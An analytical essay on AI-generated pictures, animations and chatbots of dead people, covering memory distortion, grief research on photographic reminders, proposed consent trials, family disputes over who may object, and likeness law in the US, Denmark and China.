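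Ward accepts that people are always reconstructing their memories. Imagining what a dead father would have said can change how his daughter remembers him, and so can her brother's version of a family holiday. Ward thinks AI versions of the dead add a particular risk. Part of a reply may repeat something the father wrote, part may be a reasonable guess, and part may be invented, but the reply presents all of it the same way, in his voice. Ward calls this *boundary conflation*. She compares it to reading a biography of an author you know well and believing a few false passages that someone has inserted, because you recognise most of the book as true.

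Grief makes the checking harder. Ward also thinks that people overestimate how accurate language models are, and that they trust a source that answers them more than one that can't. People who want only comfort are still at risk, because a chatbot produces new material whatever they want from it. But she thinks the harm depends on design, so a system that marked which of its words came from the dead person should carry less risk.

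Her paper is about conversation. According to SmarterArticles, a photograph is safe for memory because it adds no new claims about the person. That is roughly true of an old snapshot, as long as nobody attaches a false story to it. An invented scene does add a claim, because it shows the person somewhere they never stood, and so does an animation, because the smile it shows may not have been theirs.

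Even with the mended portrait, the grandmother may not be able to tell which parts are real, since the model may have redrawn the whole face and left no visible join. She recognises the eyes, so she has every reason to accept the mouth, just as the reader of the biography accepts the false passages. If the grandson gives her the damaged original along with the new print, she can easily compare them to see what came from the photograph and what came from the model.

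Ward's argument applies somewhat more strongly to gifts. The Chinese users knew what they had typed in and corrected the chatbot when it went wrong. The bride would have supplied nothing, since her friend chose the snapshot, the pose and the final draft. If he made her father look warmer than he had been, she would be taking in her friend's idea of him.

Mourners do some of this editing on their own. One of the Chinese users said she was gradually forgetting her father's sternness because she didn't want him to be like that. Li and Lan found that many users idealized the dead in this way. It is hard to call that a harm if it is what she wants, and painters of dead children flattered them too. It would be easier to call it a harm if her brother remembered the sternness and the family's only large, well-lit picture of their father made him look gentle.

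### When everyone knows the picture is invented

The people in the balloon experiment thought the photograph was real. Their own families had supplied the other pictures, and the ride had supposedly happened at an age most adults barely remember. The bride, by contrast, may remember her father's absence better than anything else about the day, and a composite is unlikely to persuade her that he was there.

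A picture can still influence people who know it is false. In *Changing Beliefs About Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs* (2018), Nash showed people doctored pictures of unrest at the 2012 Olympic torch relay in London and at Prince William's wedding. Some of the pictures carried a written disclaimer or looked obviously fake. The doctored pictures shifted some beliefs about the events slightly, and the openly fake ones did so about as much as the convincing ones. Many participants had only seen these public events on television, so the findings may not apply to pictures of somebody's own father, but we can't assume that labelling those pictures as fake would stop them from affecting what a mourner believes.

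The earlier study of AI chatbots gives another reason for doubt. Some of Manning's volunteers began calling the third-person narrator "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it introduced itself as speaking *about* that person. They understood the difference, but they wanted to talk to their grandparents and the framing didn't stop them.

People also forget where a memory came from. Pataranutaporn and Archiwaranguprok's paper describes somebody who uses AI to make a picture of an event more cheerful, has forgotten the edit when they return to it much later, and remembers the cheerful version. ScienceBlog describes a similar thought experiment by the philosopher Lucy Osler, in which a man with Alzheimer's disease relies on a chatbot to remember his favourite places in New York. The chatbot invents a museum and makes a picture of him there, and he may come to remember the visit. Both stories are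 illustrations rather than findings, but the second is a good reason for more caution when the picture is for a grandmother whose memory is failing.

If forgetting the source is the main danger, plausible invented scenes are riskier for memory than impossible ones. A bride whose father died before her wedding can never forget that, so she would know that a picture of him there was invented. But nothing she remembers would rule out a picture of him teaching her to swim, made from two real snapshots. In twenty years she might be unsure whether it happened, like the woman with the scarf. Requesters are unlikely to see the swimming picture as the riskier one, since it seems more modest and more respectful of his actual life.

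Knowing that her father wasn't at the wedding also doesn't help her judge whether he used to stand like that, or whether his smile really went up on the left. An animated portrait is full of such details, and nobody can label each of them. The volunteers in Colorado cared more about this sort of detail than about facts.

A widow who lived with the man for forty years can at least notice that the smile is wrong. But his grandson may have been two when he died. If the first moving picture the grandson sees of him is one a model made from the torn portrait, he has nothing to check it against, and he will probably picture the model's smile whenever he thinks of his grandfather smiling.

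## Whether an unrequested picture does more harm than a chosen one

A friend who surprises a bride with a picture of her dead father decides when she will see it. The people who talked to AI versions of their dead had all chosen when to do so. If choosing made the experience bearable, an assistant has a good reason to ask whether the mourner knows a picture is coming, but if it made little difference, asking her mostly spoils surprises. Psychologists have studied reminders of the dead for years, mainly with ordinary photographs, single words and questions sent to people's phones.

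### What happens when a reminder arrives

A widow can know that her husband is dead and still expect him out of habit. In *The nature of grief*, the philosophers Ratcliffe and Fernandez Velasco (2024) give examples such as his place at the breakfast table and the café where the couple met every Sunday. She can't change these expectations all at once, only through repeated disappointments in ordinary life. A reminder is one of these disappointments. Even long after the death, a place or an object can set off a brief but overwhelming feeling of loss.

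Part of that feeling is usually yearning, which *Co-occurrence of approach and avoidance in prolonged grief* (Eisma and Lenferink, 2023) describes as an intense, unsatisfied desire for the lost person. A memory or mental picture may also come to a mourner without her trying to recall it. *Exploring the phenomenon of intrusive mental imagery after suicide bereavement* (Quayle, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews about such images with 18 people in Britain who had each lost someone close to them to suicide.

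Many mourners want both to keep a reminder and to get away from it. *Why do mothers never stop grieving for their deceased children?* (Kark, Adams and colleagues, 2022) describes this conflict in women who long to remember a dead child but also try to avoid whatever makes the memory hurt.

However, the brain-imaging paper *Ongoing monitoring of mindwandering in avoidant grief through cortico-basal-ganglia interactions* describes attention as turning to a reminder automatically, so a mourner can push the reminder out of mind only after noticing it.

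### Photographs in a brain scanner

The best-known experiment on reminders, *Craving love?* (O'Connor, Wellisch and colleagues, 2008), had only 23 participants, all women who had lost a mother or sister to breast cancer in the previous five years. Eleven of them had complicated grief. Each woman supplied a photograph of her relative and told the story of the death, and the researchers picked 15 words from her story. They then scanned her brain while showing her 60 combinations of a face and a word. The face was her relative's or a stranger's, and the word was from her story or neutral.

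In both groups, the reminders produced activity in regions that earlier research had linked to pain. Only the women with complicated grief also responded to their own grief words with extra activity in the nucleus accumbens, a small region that helps process rewards. The stronger this response was, the more yearning a woman reported (a correlation of 0.42). O'Connor and her colleagues compared it to craving. The nucleus accumbens might still have been responding to the reminders as signs that the dead person could come back, though the researchers didn't think the women enjoyed them.

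Over the whole session, the relative's face did not produce the reward response that the words did. The researchers suspected that the women had got used to the photograph, because they saw the same one every time but 15 different words. In the first third of the session, the women with complicated grief did respond more strongly to the face.

If the researchers were right, novelty matters. The grandmother in the case of the torn portrait has probably looked at that photograph hundreds of times, whereas an invented scene is always new to its recipient. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from a follow-up analysis of part of the data. In that analysis, the correlation between brain response and yearning was 0.36, which is not significant in a group of 23 by the usual two-sided test.

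Nobody had replicated the main result by the time Ratcliffe and Fernandez Velasco reviewed the field 16 years later. They found a "conspicuous lack of robust findings" in the neuroscience of grief. O'Connor has acknowledged the problem herself, and suggests that the samples were too small, the diagnosis unreliable or the tasks unsuitable. The method of pairing photographs with words came from a smaller study of eight bereaved women, whose skin responses to the reminders were intense but very brief.

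In a later study, Kark and colleagues scanned the brains of nine mothers who had unexpectedly lost an adult child between five months and thirty years earlier. Each mother saw 30 photographs of her child mixed with photographs of strangers and recently dead celebrities. Nine other mothers did the same with pictures of a living child. The bereaved mothers responded more strongly in a network that picks out what deserves attention, and less strongly in a frontal area that the researchers link to restraining emotion. They were also much more depressed than the other mothers, so grief may not explain the whole difference.

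In *Increased Amygdala Activations during the Emotional Experience of Death-Related Pictures*, Fernández-Alcántara, Verdejo-Román and colleagues (2020) used pictures of cemeteries, accidents and terminal illness that were unrelated to the participants' own losses. The 19 people with complicated grief had more activity in the amygdala, which is important for processing emotion, than 19 people who had not recently lost anyone. Yet the two groups gave the pictures similar ratings for how unpleasant and upsetting they were, so a scan is a poor measure of how much a picture hurts.

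These experiments compare one kind of mourner with another, so they can't show whether seeing a picture changes the course of someone's grief. That would require scanning the same mourners repeatedly, and Hwang, Blair and colleagues (2026) report in *Emotion regulation in prolonged grief disorder in later life* that such data are still lacking. The women in O'Connor's study and the mothers in Kark's also brought their own photographs and knew what they would see, so neither study tested the effect of an unexpected picture.

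### When mourners decide how long to look

In a more recent experiment, mourners had some control. Eisma, de Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Prolonged grief symptoms and lingering attachment predict approach behavior toward the deceased*, asked 72 people to send in two portraits of someone who had died at least a year before. They then looked at these portraits on a screen, mixed with strangers' faces and landscapes, as if leafing through a photo album, and pressed the space bar when they were ready for the next picture.

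Bereaved people in one study looked at each portrait of the dead person for about nine seconds and at each portrait of a stranger for about two. Those with more severe grief looked longer at the dead person (a correlation of 0.32), as did those who still wanted to turn to the dead person for comfort or to share good news (0.26). When the researchers added a word such as "grave" or "death" to the portrait, the correlation with grief severity fell to 0.14, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

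Asking first protects a mourner from a shock, but it may not protect her from a picture that increases her yearning. People with severe grief lingered on photographs of the dead even when they were free to skip them. Eisma and his colleagues suggest that therapists might help such patients by discouraging excessive efforts to stay close to the dead person. The link between severe grief and lingering is only a correlation. But if pictures do increase yearning, they may least help the mourner who agrees most eagerly and soon asks for another.

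Other experiments found that some bereaved people avoid reminders of their loss. In *Is Rumination after Bereavement Linked with Loss Avoidance?*, Eisma, Schut and colleagues (2014) tracked the eyes of 54 bereaved people as they looked for ten seconds at two pictures side by side, one of the dead person and one of a stranger, each with a word on it. After the first second and a half, people who brooded a lot about their loss spent less time than others looking at the dead person's picture when it carried a word about death. In *Avoidance of Bereavement-Related Stimuli in Chinese Individuals Experiencing Prolonged Grief*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2017) also found that people with severe grief turned their attention away from reminders of bereavement.

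These findings may be compatible, since a mourner can be drawn to the person who died and still avoid the fact of the death. According to Eisma and colleagues' summary of the survey by Eisma and Lenferink, about a third of bereaved people were likely to do both, and they had more severe grief than people less inclined to do either.

The researchers in the eye-tracking study added the words because a photograph alone is ambiguous. It may remind one mourner of a happy afternoon and another of the funeral. The bride's friend has the same problem. He wants the picture to show her father with her on the day, but it may only remind her that he was absent.

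Viewing the portraits seems to have done little harm to the participants in the 2025 experiment. One of the 72 wanted to talk about her emotional reaction afterwards, and a single meeting with a psychologist was enough. This is reassuring about photographs that mourners choose themselves and can dismiss with one key, but it is less useful for judging pictures that come as a surprise, because all the participants knew what was coming.

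### Grief over the course of a day

Researchers have followed grief outside the laboratory with *experience sampling*, in which an app asks people several times a day how they have been feeling. In *Fluctuations of prolonged grief disorder reactions in the daily life*, Lenferink, Terback and colleagues (2024) surveyed 38 bereaved people five times a day for two weeks, an average of six years after the death. The researchers found that the old idea that grief comes in waves rested mostly on theory and anecdote.

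*Daily life after the death of a loved one*, a review by Ergun, Topal and colleagues (2026), found that participants' grief rose and fell within a single day, even long after the death. Sadness varied the most, followed by intrusive thoughts or images and yearning. People with more severe grief had larger swings. However, many participants reported hardly any of some symptoms, and the study didn't identify what set off the surges.

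Grief seems to vary with place and company. *An experience sampling study exploring associations between contextual factors and prolonged grief* (2025) followed 53 bereaved people and found that they avoided reminders more when they were away from home. They were more preoccupied with the loss, and it felt less real to them, when they were alone than when they were in pleasant company. Loneliness grew as the day went on. A picture that arrives on a widow's phone at eleven at night may therefore come at a bad moment, though the study can't show whether being alone made people dwell on the loss or dwelling on it made them keep to themselves.

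A friend also can't easily guess how steady a mourner is. *Profiles of fluctuating prolonged grief disorder reactions using experience sampling data* (2026) sorted 228 people into five groups by how severe their grief was and how much it varied. Two groups had moderate grief, which fluctuated moderately in one (46 per cent of the sample) and a lot in the other (20 per cent). A woman in the second group might seem much like a woman in the first when her friend sees her on Thursday, but be in a very different state when she opens his message on Saturday.

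One trial comes fairly close to testing reminders that mourners don't seek out. In *Exploring reactivity effects of self-monitoring prolonged grief reactions in daily life*, Franzen and Lenferink (2025) recruited 184 Dutch adults who had lost someone three to six months earlier. They randomly assigned about half of them to answer questions about their grief five times a day for two weeks, or up to 70 interruptions, while the rest waited. The people who answered questions ended up with no more grief, depression or post-traumatic stress than those who waited, although some researchers had feared that such questions would be too confronting. Among them, those who began with the most severe grief were more likely to improve.

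This counts against the idea that any reminder at an unchosen moment does lasting harm. But the participants had agreed to the questions in advance, and a question on a screen is much milder than a picture of a dead husband. The trial also measured symptoms over two weeks, so it would have missed fifteen minutes of distress after a prompt. Participants in such studies may also have a hard time. Ergun and colleagues describe a diary study of 34 recently widowed women whose anxiety rose over 98 days, but without a comparison group, the study can't show whether the diary was the cause.

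Like the friend's surprise, the memory feature on a phone or social network picks an old photograph and shows it to someone who didn't ask for it. Ergun and colleagues found 18 studies that followed bereaved people day by day, covering emotions, sleep, couples' relationships and the method itself. None was designed to measure reactions to photographs shown unasked, so the studies give no figure for how often mourners find them welcome, painful or both.

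Researchers could get that figure quite easily by adding three questions to the daily prompts: whether a reminder had appeared since the last one, whether the mourner had looked for it, and how it had felt. Asking at the time would be better than asking months later. In one of the reviewed studies, people reported less yearning and loneliness in the moment than in interviews about the previous weeks. A survey that relied on memory might therefore make automatic reminders seem more painful than they were.

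### Therapists use reminders deliberately

Reminders can also be part of treatment. In *exposure therapy*, a patient faces memories, places or objects she has been avoiding, on the theory that avoidance stops her from taking in the loss. Eisma and colleagues cite several trials in which exposure therapy, alone or added to other treatment, reduced symptoms of prolonged grief, including a 2014 randomised trial by Bryant and colleagues. In other studies, cognitive behavioural therapy helped patients partly by reducing their avoidance of the loss.

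This is strong evidence against treating every painful reminder as a harm. A defender of surprises could go further and argue that a mourner who would refuse a picture may be the person who needs to see one. Some patients probably would refuse exposure if a therapist simply asked whether they wanted it.

But exposure therapy and the wedding picture confront the mourner with nearly opposite things. The therapist helps the patient face the fact that her father is dead, perhaps by visiting the grave or going over the day he died. The friend's picture shows him alive and well at an event he missed. It is like the portraits in the space-bar experiment that showed the dead person without the word "death", which people with severe grief showed no sign of avoiding. Some treatment programmes ask patients to spend less time on things that make the dead person feel close, although Eisma and colleagues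 note that no trial has tested this technique on its own.

The circumstances differ as well. A patient has asked for help, and her therapist assesses her before they begin. They agree on what she will face and when. If it goes badly, the therapist is in the room and can slow down, and they meet again the next week. The friend sends a file once and may not be there when the recipient opens it.

Trials of exposure can't show which of these protections matters most, because patients in both the exposure and comparison groups have agreed to therapy and have a therapist. The trials can show that exposure adds something under those conditions, but not that it would harm a patient who hadn't agreed to it. Franzen and Lenferink's participants had also agreed to take part, but no therapist guided them through the questions. They did no worse than those who waited, which suggests that mild reminders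 don't require a therapist.

### Who is at greater risk

The chance that a mourner has prolonged grief disorder depends heavily on how the person died. *Bereavement issues and prolonged grief disorder* cites a pooled estimate of 9.8 per cent (plausible range about 7 to 14) after mostly non-violent deaths, from 14 studies of 8,035 people. For violent and other unnatural deaths, Franzen and Lenferink cite an estimate of 50 per cent. On these figures, someone who sent videos to ten people bereaved by murder or suicide would reach about five with the disorder, compared with about one if the deaths had been from ordinary illnesses.

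Both estimates may be too high for the general public. A representative German survey that Lenferink and colleagues cite found the disorder in only about 3 per cent of bereaved people. Individual studies of mostly natural deaths have found rates from 2 per cent in Israel to 25 per cent among somewhat older people in the Netherlands. People who volunteer for grief research may also be struggling more than those who don't. Even if the exact percentages are unreliable, the gap in rates between natural and violent deaths is large enough to matter. *When the body speaks of loss* reports that about three times as many people have some symptoms of the disorder as have the disorder itself.

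A violent death can cause post-traumatic stress as well as prolonged grief. *Prevalence and Co-Occurrence of Psychiatric Conditions Among Bereaved Adults* distinguishes prolonged grief, which is mainly distress at being separated from someone, from post-traumatic stress, which comes from a terrifying event. A smiling portrait of a murdered son may bring on prolonged grief, while a video in which he describes his own killing could easily bring on both.

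The mourner's relationship to the dead person also matters. Kark and colleagues call the loss of a child the strongest predictor of enduring grief. The singer Qiao Renliang was an only son who took his own life, so his parents were at high risk because of both their relationship to him and the way he died. The fan who re-created him would have known both facts from the news. Strangers often know how a famous person died and who survived him, even when they know nothing else about the family.

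Time since the death is a less reliable guide to the risk of harm than people tend to assume. Lenferink and colleagues describe three common courses of grief. Most often it starts mild and stays mild. In a smaller group it starts severe and gradually eases, and in the smallest it stays severe. Waiting a year before sending a picture makes little difference to mourners in the first group, helps those in the second, and may do nothing for those in the third. How the mourner was coping about six months after the death is probably more informative, because symptoms in that period predict later ones. In O'Connor's study, the time since the death had no detectable relationship with the women's reward response.

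There is least evidence about the risk to people who had a bad relationship with the dead person. Spitale and Germani raise the possibility that a survivor of domestic abuse will come across an AI version of the abuser, which could clearly be dreadful. Researchers don't yet know how ordinary mixed feelings about the dead person affect people's reactions to a picture. The experiments generally recruited people who had lost "a loved one", and a woman who was partly relieved when her father died may not have thought the invitation was meant for her.

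The studies also deliberately left out some of the most vulnerable people. The space-bar experiment and both of Lenferink's studies excluded anyone at high risk of suicide, and the trial of daily questions referred people with a suicide plan to their doctors, so the reassuring results don't apply to these people. Researchers can ask about suicidal thoughts before they show anyone a photograph, but the bride's friend is unlikely to ask, and an assistant that knows her only through him can't ask her.

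### Testing choice itself

None of these studies compares AI pictures that mourners requested with pictures they received without asking. The indirect evidence suggests that people cope well with reminders they have agreed to, but it doesn't show that they cope badly with reminders they haven't agreed to. Unrequested pictures may upset people because they come without warning, because they come at a bad moment, or because the mourner would never have wanted one, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

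With a small change, the space-bar experiment could test one of them. Half of the participants would control how long they looked at photographs of their own relatives. Each of the others would also see photographs of their own relative, but for exactly as long as a partner in the first half had chosen to look. Both halves would spend the same time looking, so if the second half were more upset, lack of control would be the likely reason. But the participants would still know which photographs were coming, and the bride lacks much more than a few seconds' control over a familiar portrait.

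A fuller trial would recruit mourners together with a friend. Each mourner would agree that at some point in the next three months her friend might send her an AI picture of the person she had lost. Every friend would make the picture before learning how it would reach her, so that no group got more careful pictures than another. The researchers would then assign the pairs at random to one of three groups:

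| Group | What the mourner receives |
|---|---|
| Surprise | A message that opens with the picture |
| Warning | A message saying what the picture shows, then the picture an hour later |
| Choice | The same description, with a link she can open whenever she likes or never |

Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the warning, and comparing the last two would show the added effect of choice. Researchers could use phone prompts to record how mourners felt over the following days, and a questionnaire a month later to detect any lasting change in their grief. They should also ask whether the mourners were glad to have had the picture, since a picture can make someone cry and still be welcome. The analysis would have to include the people in the choice group who never opened the link. Otherwise, it would compare everyone who got a surprise with only those who felt ready to look,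 making choice seem safer than it was.

Suppose an unrequested picture upset 20 per cent of mourners for the rest of the day, and a picture they opened through a link upset 10 per cent. A trial would need about 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. It would need about 2,300 in each group to study a rarer, more serious reaction that affected 2 per cent of people shown an unrequested picture and 1 per cent of those given a link.

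Even a large trial would probably underestimate the harm of pictures that come as a real surprise. Mourners who dread such pictures wouldn't sign up, and those who did would know one might come. Researchers can't ethically avoid this problem by sending pictures of the dead to people who haven't consented. Spitale and Germani cite Lindemann's proposal to treat griefbots as experimental therapeutic devices that must be shown to be safe and effective before wide use. That standard would be practical for a company that sells a grief service, but hardly for a friend with an ordinary image tool.

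The trial would still be useful to him. If the warning provided most of the benefit, he could tell the bride an hour ahead what he was going to send and keep much of the surprise. If only the link helped, he would have to accept that she might never open it.

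## Who can speak for the dead person and the family

A warning or a link lets a mourner decide whether to look at a picture, but it doesn't help when two mourners disagree about whether the picture should exist.

Suppose a daughter asks an assistant for a picture of her late mother in the garden of the flat her father moved into last year. She wants to give it to him on his seventieth birthday. Her brother finds out and objects. He says their mother hated having her picture taken and never saw that garden. He keeps the family albums and is the executor of their mother's will. Their father doesn't know about the picture or the disagreement.

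The brother can give several reasons why his objection should count, and each supports a different demand. He has lost his mother too, and he has decades of evidence about what she liked. But the same is true of his sister, so kinship can't settle an argument between them. Kinship is also only a rough guide to closeness, since a neighbour who nursed a woman through her last illness may know her wishes better than a child who rarely phoned.

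Owning the albums lets the brother refuse to lend a print, but not much more. The copyright in a snapshot usually belongs to whoever took it, perhaps an uncle, and owning the print or the copyright doesn't give anyone ownership of the mother's face. In practice, having a photograph matters a great deal, because an assistant will work from whatever file the user uploads, and the sister already has dozens on her phone. Software often lets people who have access act without checking that they have the authority. When van Kempen and colleagues tested requests about dead users on ChatGPT, its answers suggested that anyone with access to the account could have the chat history deleted, with no check that the user had died. The brother has a better claim if he is in the photograph, but his sister can meet that objection by cropping him out.

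As executor, he collects his mother's property, pays her debts and distributes what is left. For an ordinary estate, this often takes no more than a year or two. If she had written in her will that nobody should re-create her, he would have good reason to enforce it. She didn't, and his authority over her property hardly extends to a picture of her made as a birthday present.

The father's claim doesn't depend on any of this. He is the one who will open the parcel, so if he doesn't want to see the picture, his children shouldn't give it to him, whatever they have agreed. But his approval wouldn't settle everything, because if he hangs the picture in the hall, his son will have to walk past it on every visit.

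The brother's best argument is probably his memory of how his mother felt about cameras, which doesn't depend on the albums or the will. His sister may remember it differently, and the assistant hears only from her. The assistant could at least ask her whether anyone close to her mother would mind the picture. If she says her brother would, but that he objects to everything, the assistant could suggest that she describe the picture to her father before giving it to him.

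### Objecting without a veto

Few services seem to have planned for the brother. Shi and DiFranzo's audit of 93 systems found 82 with little or no public guidance on objecting. It also found 82, not all the same ones, with little or no public information about consent and who had the authority to create a re-creation. Of the 53 systems that re-create dead people, 49 had little or no guidance on objecting, and 51 had little or no information on consent and authority. Among 23 related tools, such as voice cloners and services that imitate a living person's character, the counts were 18 for objecting and 14 for consent and authority.

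The researchers counted information as thin if it was missing, ambiguous or generic, or if it depended on the requester. In 53 systems, the only evidence of permission was the uploader's own assertion, and another 12 were unclear about it. The total rose from these 65 to 82 only when the researchers also considered whether the pages dealt with disagreements among relatives or carers, so the finding partly reflects that companies don't expect such disagreements. For objections, 52 systems offered a general reporting process, 12 gave only an email address and 18 had no visible way to object. The other 11 described a clearer procedure for impersonation or removal.

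One person did most of the coding, and nobody measured whether a second coder would have agreed. The researchers repeated the count without the 20 systems whose records they trusted least. Of the remaining 73, 64 had little on consent or authority and 62 had little on objections. These proportions are similar to those in the full count, so a few obscure websites probably didn't produce the result, but another coder might still have been more generous about what counted as clear. The researchers didn't open accounts or send test complaints. They also included an ordinary image tool only if its maker advertised a memorial or similar use, so the audit is a poor guide to general assistants.

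Seventeen of the systems were for dead pets. A dog can't give permission, so any dispute is between the people who looked after it. Shi and DiFranzo imagine one owner uploading photographs and setting up messages in the dog's voice, while the other likes the photographs but can't stand the messages. None of the 17 systems explained what would happen if owners disagreed like this. The siblings are in much the same position if they can't establish what their mother wanted.

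Shi and DiFranzo argue that the right to re-create somebody is shared among several people and organisations, and that the shares change as the re-creation passes to new owners and audiences. They call this *relational authority*. It means a company can't rely on a single permission collected at the start. Michael Bommer, who was dying of cancer, recorded 300 phrases for a company called Eternos so that a talking version of him could answer his family's questions. His wife was unsure whether she would use it, and his consent couldn't settle that for her, just as the imaginary Henry's consent couldn't settle it for his children.

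They want people affected by a re-creation to have *standing*, meaning a right to have an objection considered, but not an automatic veto. A person could qualify if the re-creation uses their data, their likeness or photographs they share, if they cared for the dead person, if they have a family or estate role, or if they have been exposed to the re-creation. The company would have to accept the objection for review, keep a copy of the disputed material, state who or what authorized the re-creation and explain its decision. It could, for example, remove one photograph, or pause a cloned voice while it checked.

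Giving every relative a veto seems wrong, because it would let the most reluctant one decide. Suppose a dead woman has five close relatives, and each has a one in five chance of objecting to a picture. If they decided independently, at least one would object about two-thirds of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). Relatives influence one another, so the real figure would probably be lower, but it would still rise with the size of the family. If the other relatives had no say at all, though, the first one to ask for a picture would decide for everyone.

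After the review, an employee would still have to decide what to do based on two accounts of a stranger's mother. Shi and DiFranzo's proposal also works better for a chatbot that a company keeps running, or a video on a public website, than for a picture given as a birthday present. By the time the brother hears about the picture, his sister has downloaded it, so the company has nothing left to pause. He may not know which company to write to. For private gifts, the assistant would have to raise the question before making the picture, and it could rely only on the sister's answer.

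### What OpenAI offered estates

OpenAI did give the estates of public figures a way to object. In October 2025, within weeks of releasing Sora 2, it stopped users from making videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) describes a fake clip of him swearing during a famous speech, posted beneath OpenAI's own announcement. In a joint statement with the estate, the company said that public figures and their families should ultimately control how their likeness is used. Authorised representatives or estate owners could ask it to keep a person out of Sora's videos.

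Earlier that month, OpenAI had offered this to representatives of "recently deceased" public figures. King had been dead for 57 years, so a complaint from a well-known estate seems to have mattered more than the date of his death. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) noted in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* that it wasn't clear who would count as a public or historical figure, or whether people would have to ask case by case.

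OpenAI also acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures. King's daughter Bernice, a lawyer and minister who runs the King Center, replied that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech. They were foolishness." That fairly describes the swearing clip. But an estate that opts out also blocks a teacher's careful re-creation of a speech, and some families will want to block accurate but unflattering portrayals.

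Rosenberg, in *Forgiveness Before Permission*, objects that the arrangement also makes estates search the internet for misuse and ask for its removal, when the company could have prevented the misuse. Users had already flooded Sora with videos of King by the time OpenAI acted.

An estate doesn't necessarily speak for the people who are grieving, either. Robin Williams left the rights to his name and likeness to a charitable foundation and barred their use for 25 years. Under OpenAI's rule, the foundation would be the obvious body to write in, though his daughter was the one who kept receiving the videos. An estate could also welcome such videos because they keep a dead star popular, and the star's children would have no separate way to refuse.

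Private people have no estate office. The executor for the mother in the garden may already have finished his work, and he has never thought about managing how her face is used. An opt-out by name would also miss the sister's request, as a register of refusals would, because she will upload a snapshot and type "my mum" instead of a name.

Private people need this protection too, though a company might reasonably say they need it less, since thousands of strangers are unlikely to make videos of them. One stranger can be enough to hurt a family, as the chatbot of Jennifer Crecente showed, and most private families couldn't raise the public outcry that her case did.

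### What the law covers

The law tends to help the same people as OpenAI's rule, because much of it protects famous people's likenesses as property. The table compares the main laws and proposals as they apply to pictures of dead people. The last column assumes that someone sends a picture to one mourner and never posts it.

| Law or proposal | Who may object | To what | Picture sent privately |
|---|---|---|---|
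| California | Heirs who together hold more than half of the right | Commercial use of a famous person; realistic replicas in videos and recordings | A still, no; a video, possibly |
| New York | Heirs or others who hold the right | Commercial use of a famous person; replicas of performers | Very unlikely |
| Denmark's 2025 bill | Presumably the heirs | Realistic imitations of anyone, made available to the public | No |
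| China's Civil Code and 2026 court guidelines | Spouse, children and parents; failing them, other close relatives | Unauthorised likenesses that infringe the dead person's name, image or reputation | Possibly |
| China's draft rules on virtual humans | Users and the public, through complaints | Services offered to the public | Probably not a still |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Only living people shown in the photograph | Use of their own data | Not against the sender |
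| EU AI Act | Nobody gains a right to stop the picture | Deepfakes without a label | No |
| US cases on death images | Close relatives, in their own right | Release of real images of the death | Untested for AI pictures |

### Rights that heirs inherit

In much of the United States, heirs inherit a *right of publicity*, which lets them control the commercial use of a famous person's name and likeness. King's own case helped to establish it in 1982, when the Supreme Court of Georgia ruled against a company selling plastic busts of him. The court held that the right could pass to his heirs even though he had never used it to make money. Bernice King pointed out in 2025 that many states let an estate keep this control for up to 100 years. Rosenberg notes that other states have no right of publicity, and he describes the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill against unauthorised replicas, as a proposal.

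California's right lasts 70 years. It protects people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died, or gained it because of their death. The second condition might help the family of a murder victim whose case becomes famous, but the mother in the garden meets neither condition. The right originally covered merchandise and advertising, and AB 1836, a law in force since January 2025, extended it to realistic digital replicas in films, videos and sound recordings. Anyone who makes or distributes one without consent can owe the heirs $10,000 or more, with exceptions for news, satire, documentaries and some other uses.

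Because AB 1836 applies to making a replica as well as distributing it, a fan who emailed a dead singer's parents a replica video of their son might be liable even without posting it. A still picture isn't an audiovisual work, so the law wouldn't prevent the fan from sending one.

California also has an unusually exact rule for settling family disputes. If a famous person leaves a spouse and children but no instructions, the spouse gets half of the right and the children divide the other half. Relatives who together hold more than half can act for everyone. Suppose the mother in the garden had been a film star. Her husband would hold 50 per cent, and her son and daughter 25 per cent each. Her husband and either child could outvote the other child, but the two children couldn't authorise anything without him because together they would hold exactly half.

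So if the daughter wanted to surprise her father with a video, she could reach a majority only with his consent. The rule was designed for dividing licensing income, not for family gifts. Still, it gives the widower more weight than either child, as many families probably would.

New York's law is narrower, protecting only people who died after late May 2021 while living in the state, and the protection lasts for 40 years after death. The general rule applies only if the person's identity had commercial value. A separate rule on digital replicas, which the state tightened in December 2025, covers only people who had performed for a living, so a retired bus driver's children, for example, would have no claim under either rule.

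In 2025, Denmark's government proposed instead to protect everyone's face and voice through copyright law. The bill would prohibit sharing a realistic digital imitation of a person with the public without consent, and the protection would last for 50 years after the person's death. The bus driver's family would have the same protection as a film star's. But the bill covers only what people share publicly, so the sister could give her father the picture without breaching it, but might need consent to post it.

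### China's courts and regulators

China goes furthest in letting relatives defend an ordinary dead person. Under Article 994 of its Civil Code, the spouse, children and parents can sue anyone who infringes the dead person's name, likeness, reputation or privacy. If none of them is alive, other close relatives can sue. They don't have to show that the dead person was famous or had commercial value, and the law doesn't rank the spouse above the children.

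On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court explained how judges should apply this to AI. According to Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination*, the section on "reviving" the dead lets relatives seek damages when somebody makes or uses a digital likeness without authorisation and harms the dead person's name, image or reputation. The parents of the singer Qiao Renliang would have a strong case under this guidance.

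Whether the guidelines cover a privately sent picture depends on their wording, which 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), the court's own announcement, gives in full. For living people, the guidelines deal with someone who generates a recognisable likeness without consent and then uses and publicises it. The sentence about the dead mentions making and using a likeness, but not publicising it. Read literally, it could cover a picture that only one person ever sees.

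The relatives must also show an infringement, but the guidelines don't make clear whether a kind picture infringes anything. A judge might decide that any unauthorised use of a dead woman's face infringes her likeness, or might require some damage to how people see her. The brother could sue over the garden picture under the first reading, but would almost certainly lose under the second. It is also unclear who has to authorise the use of her likeness. The sister is a close relative too, and she would say she authorised it herself.

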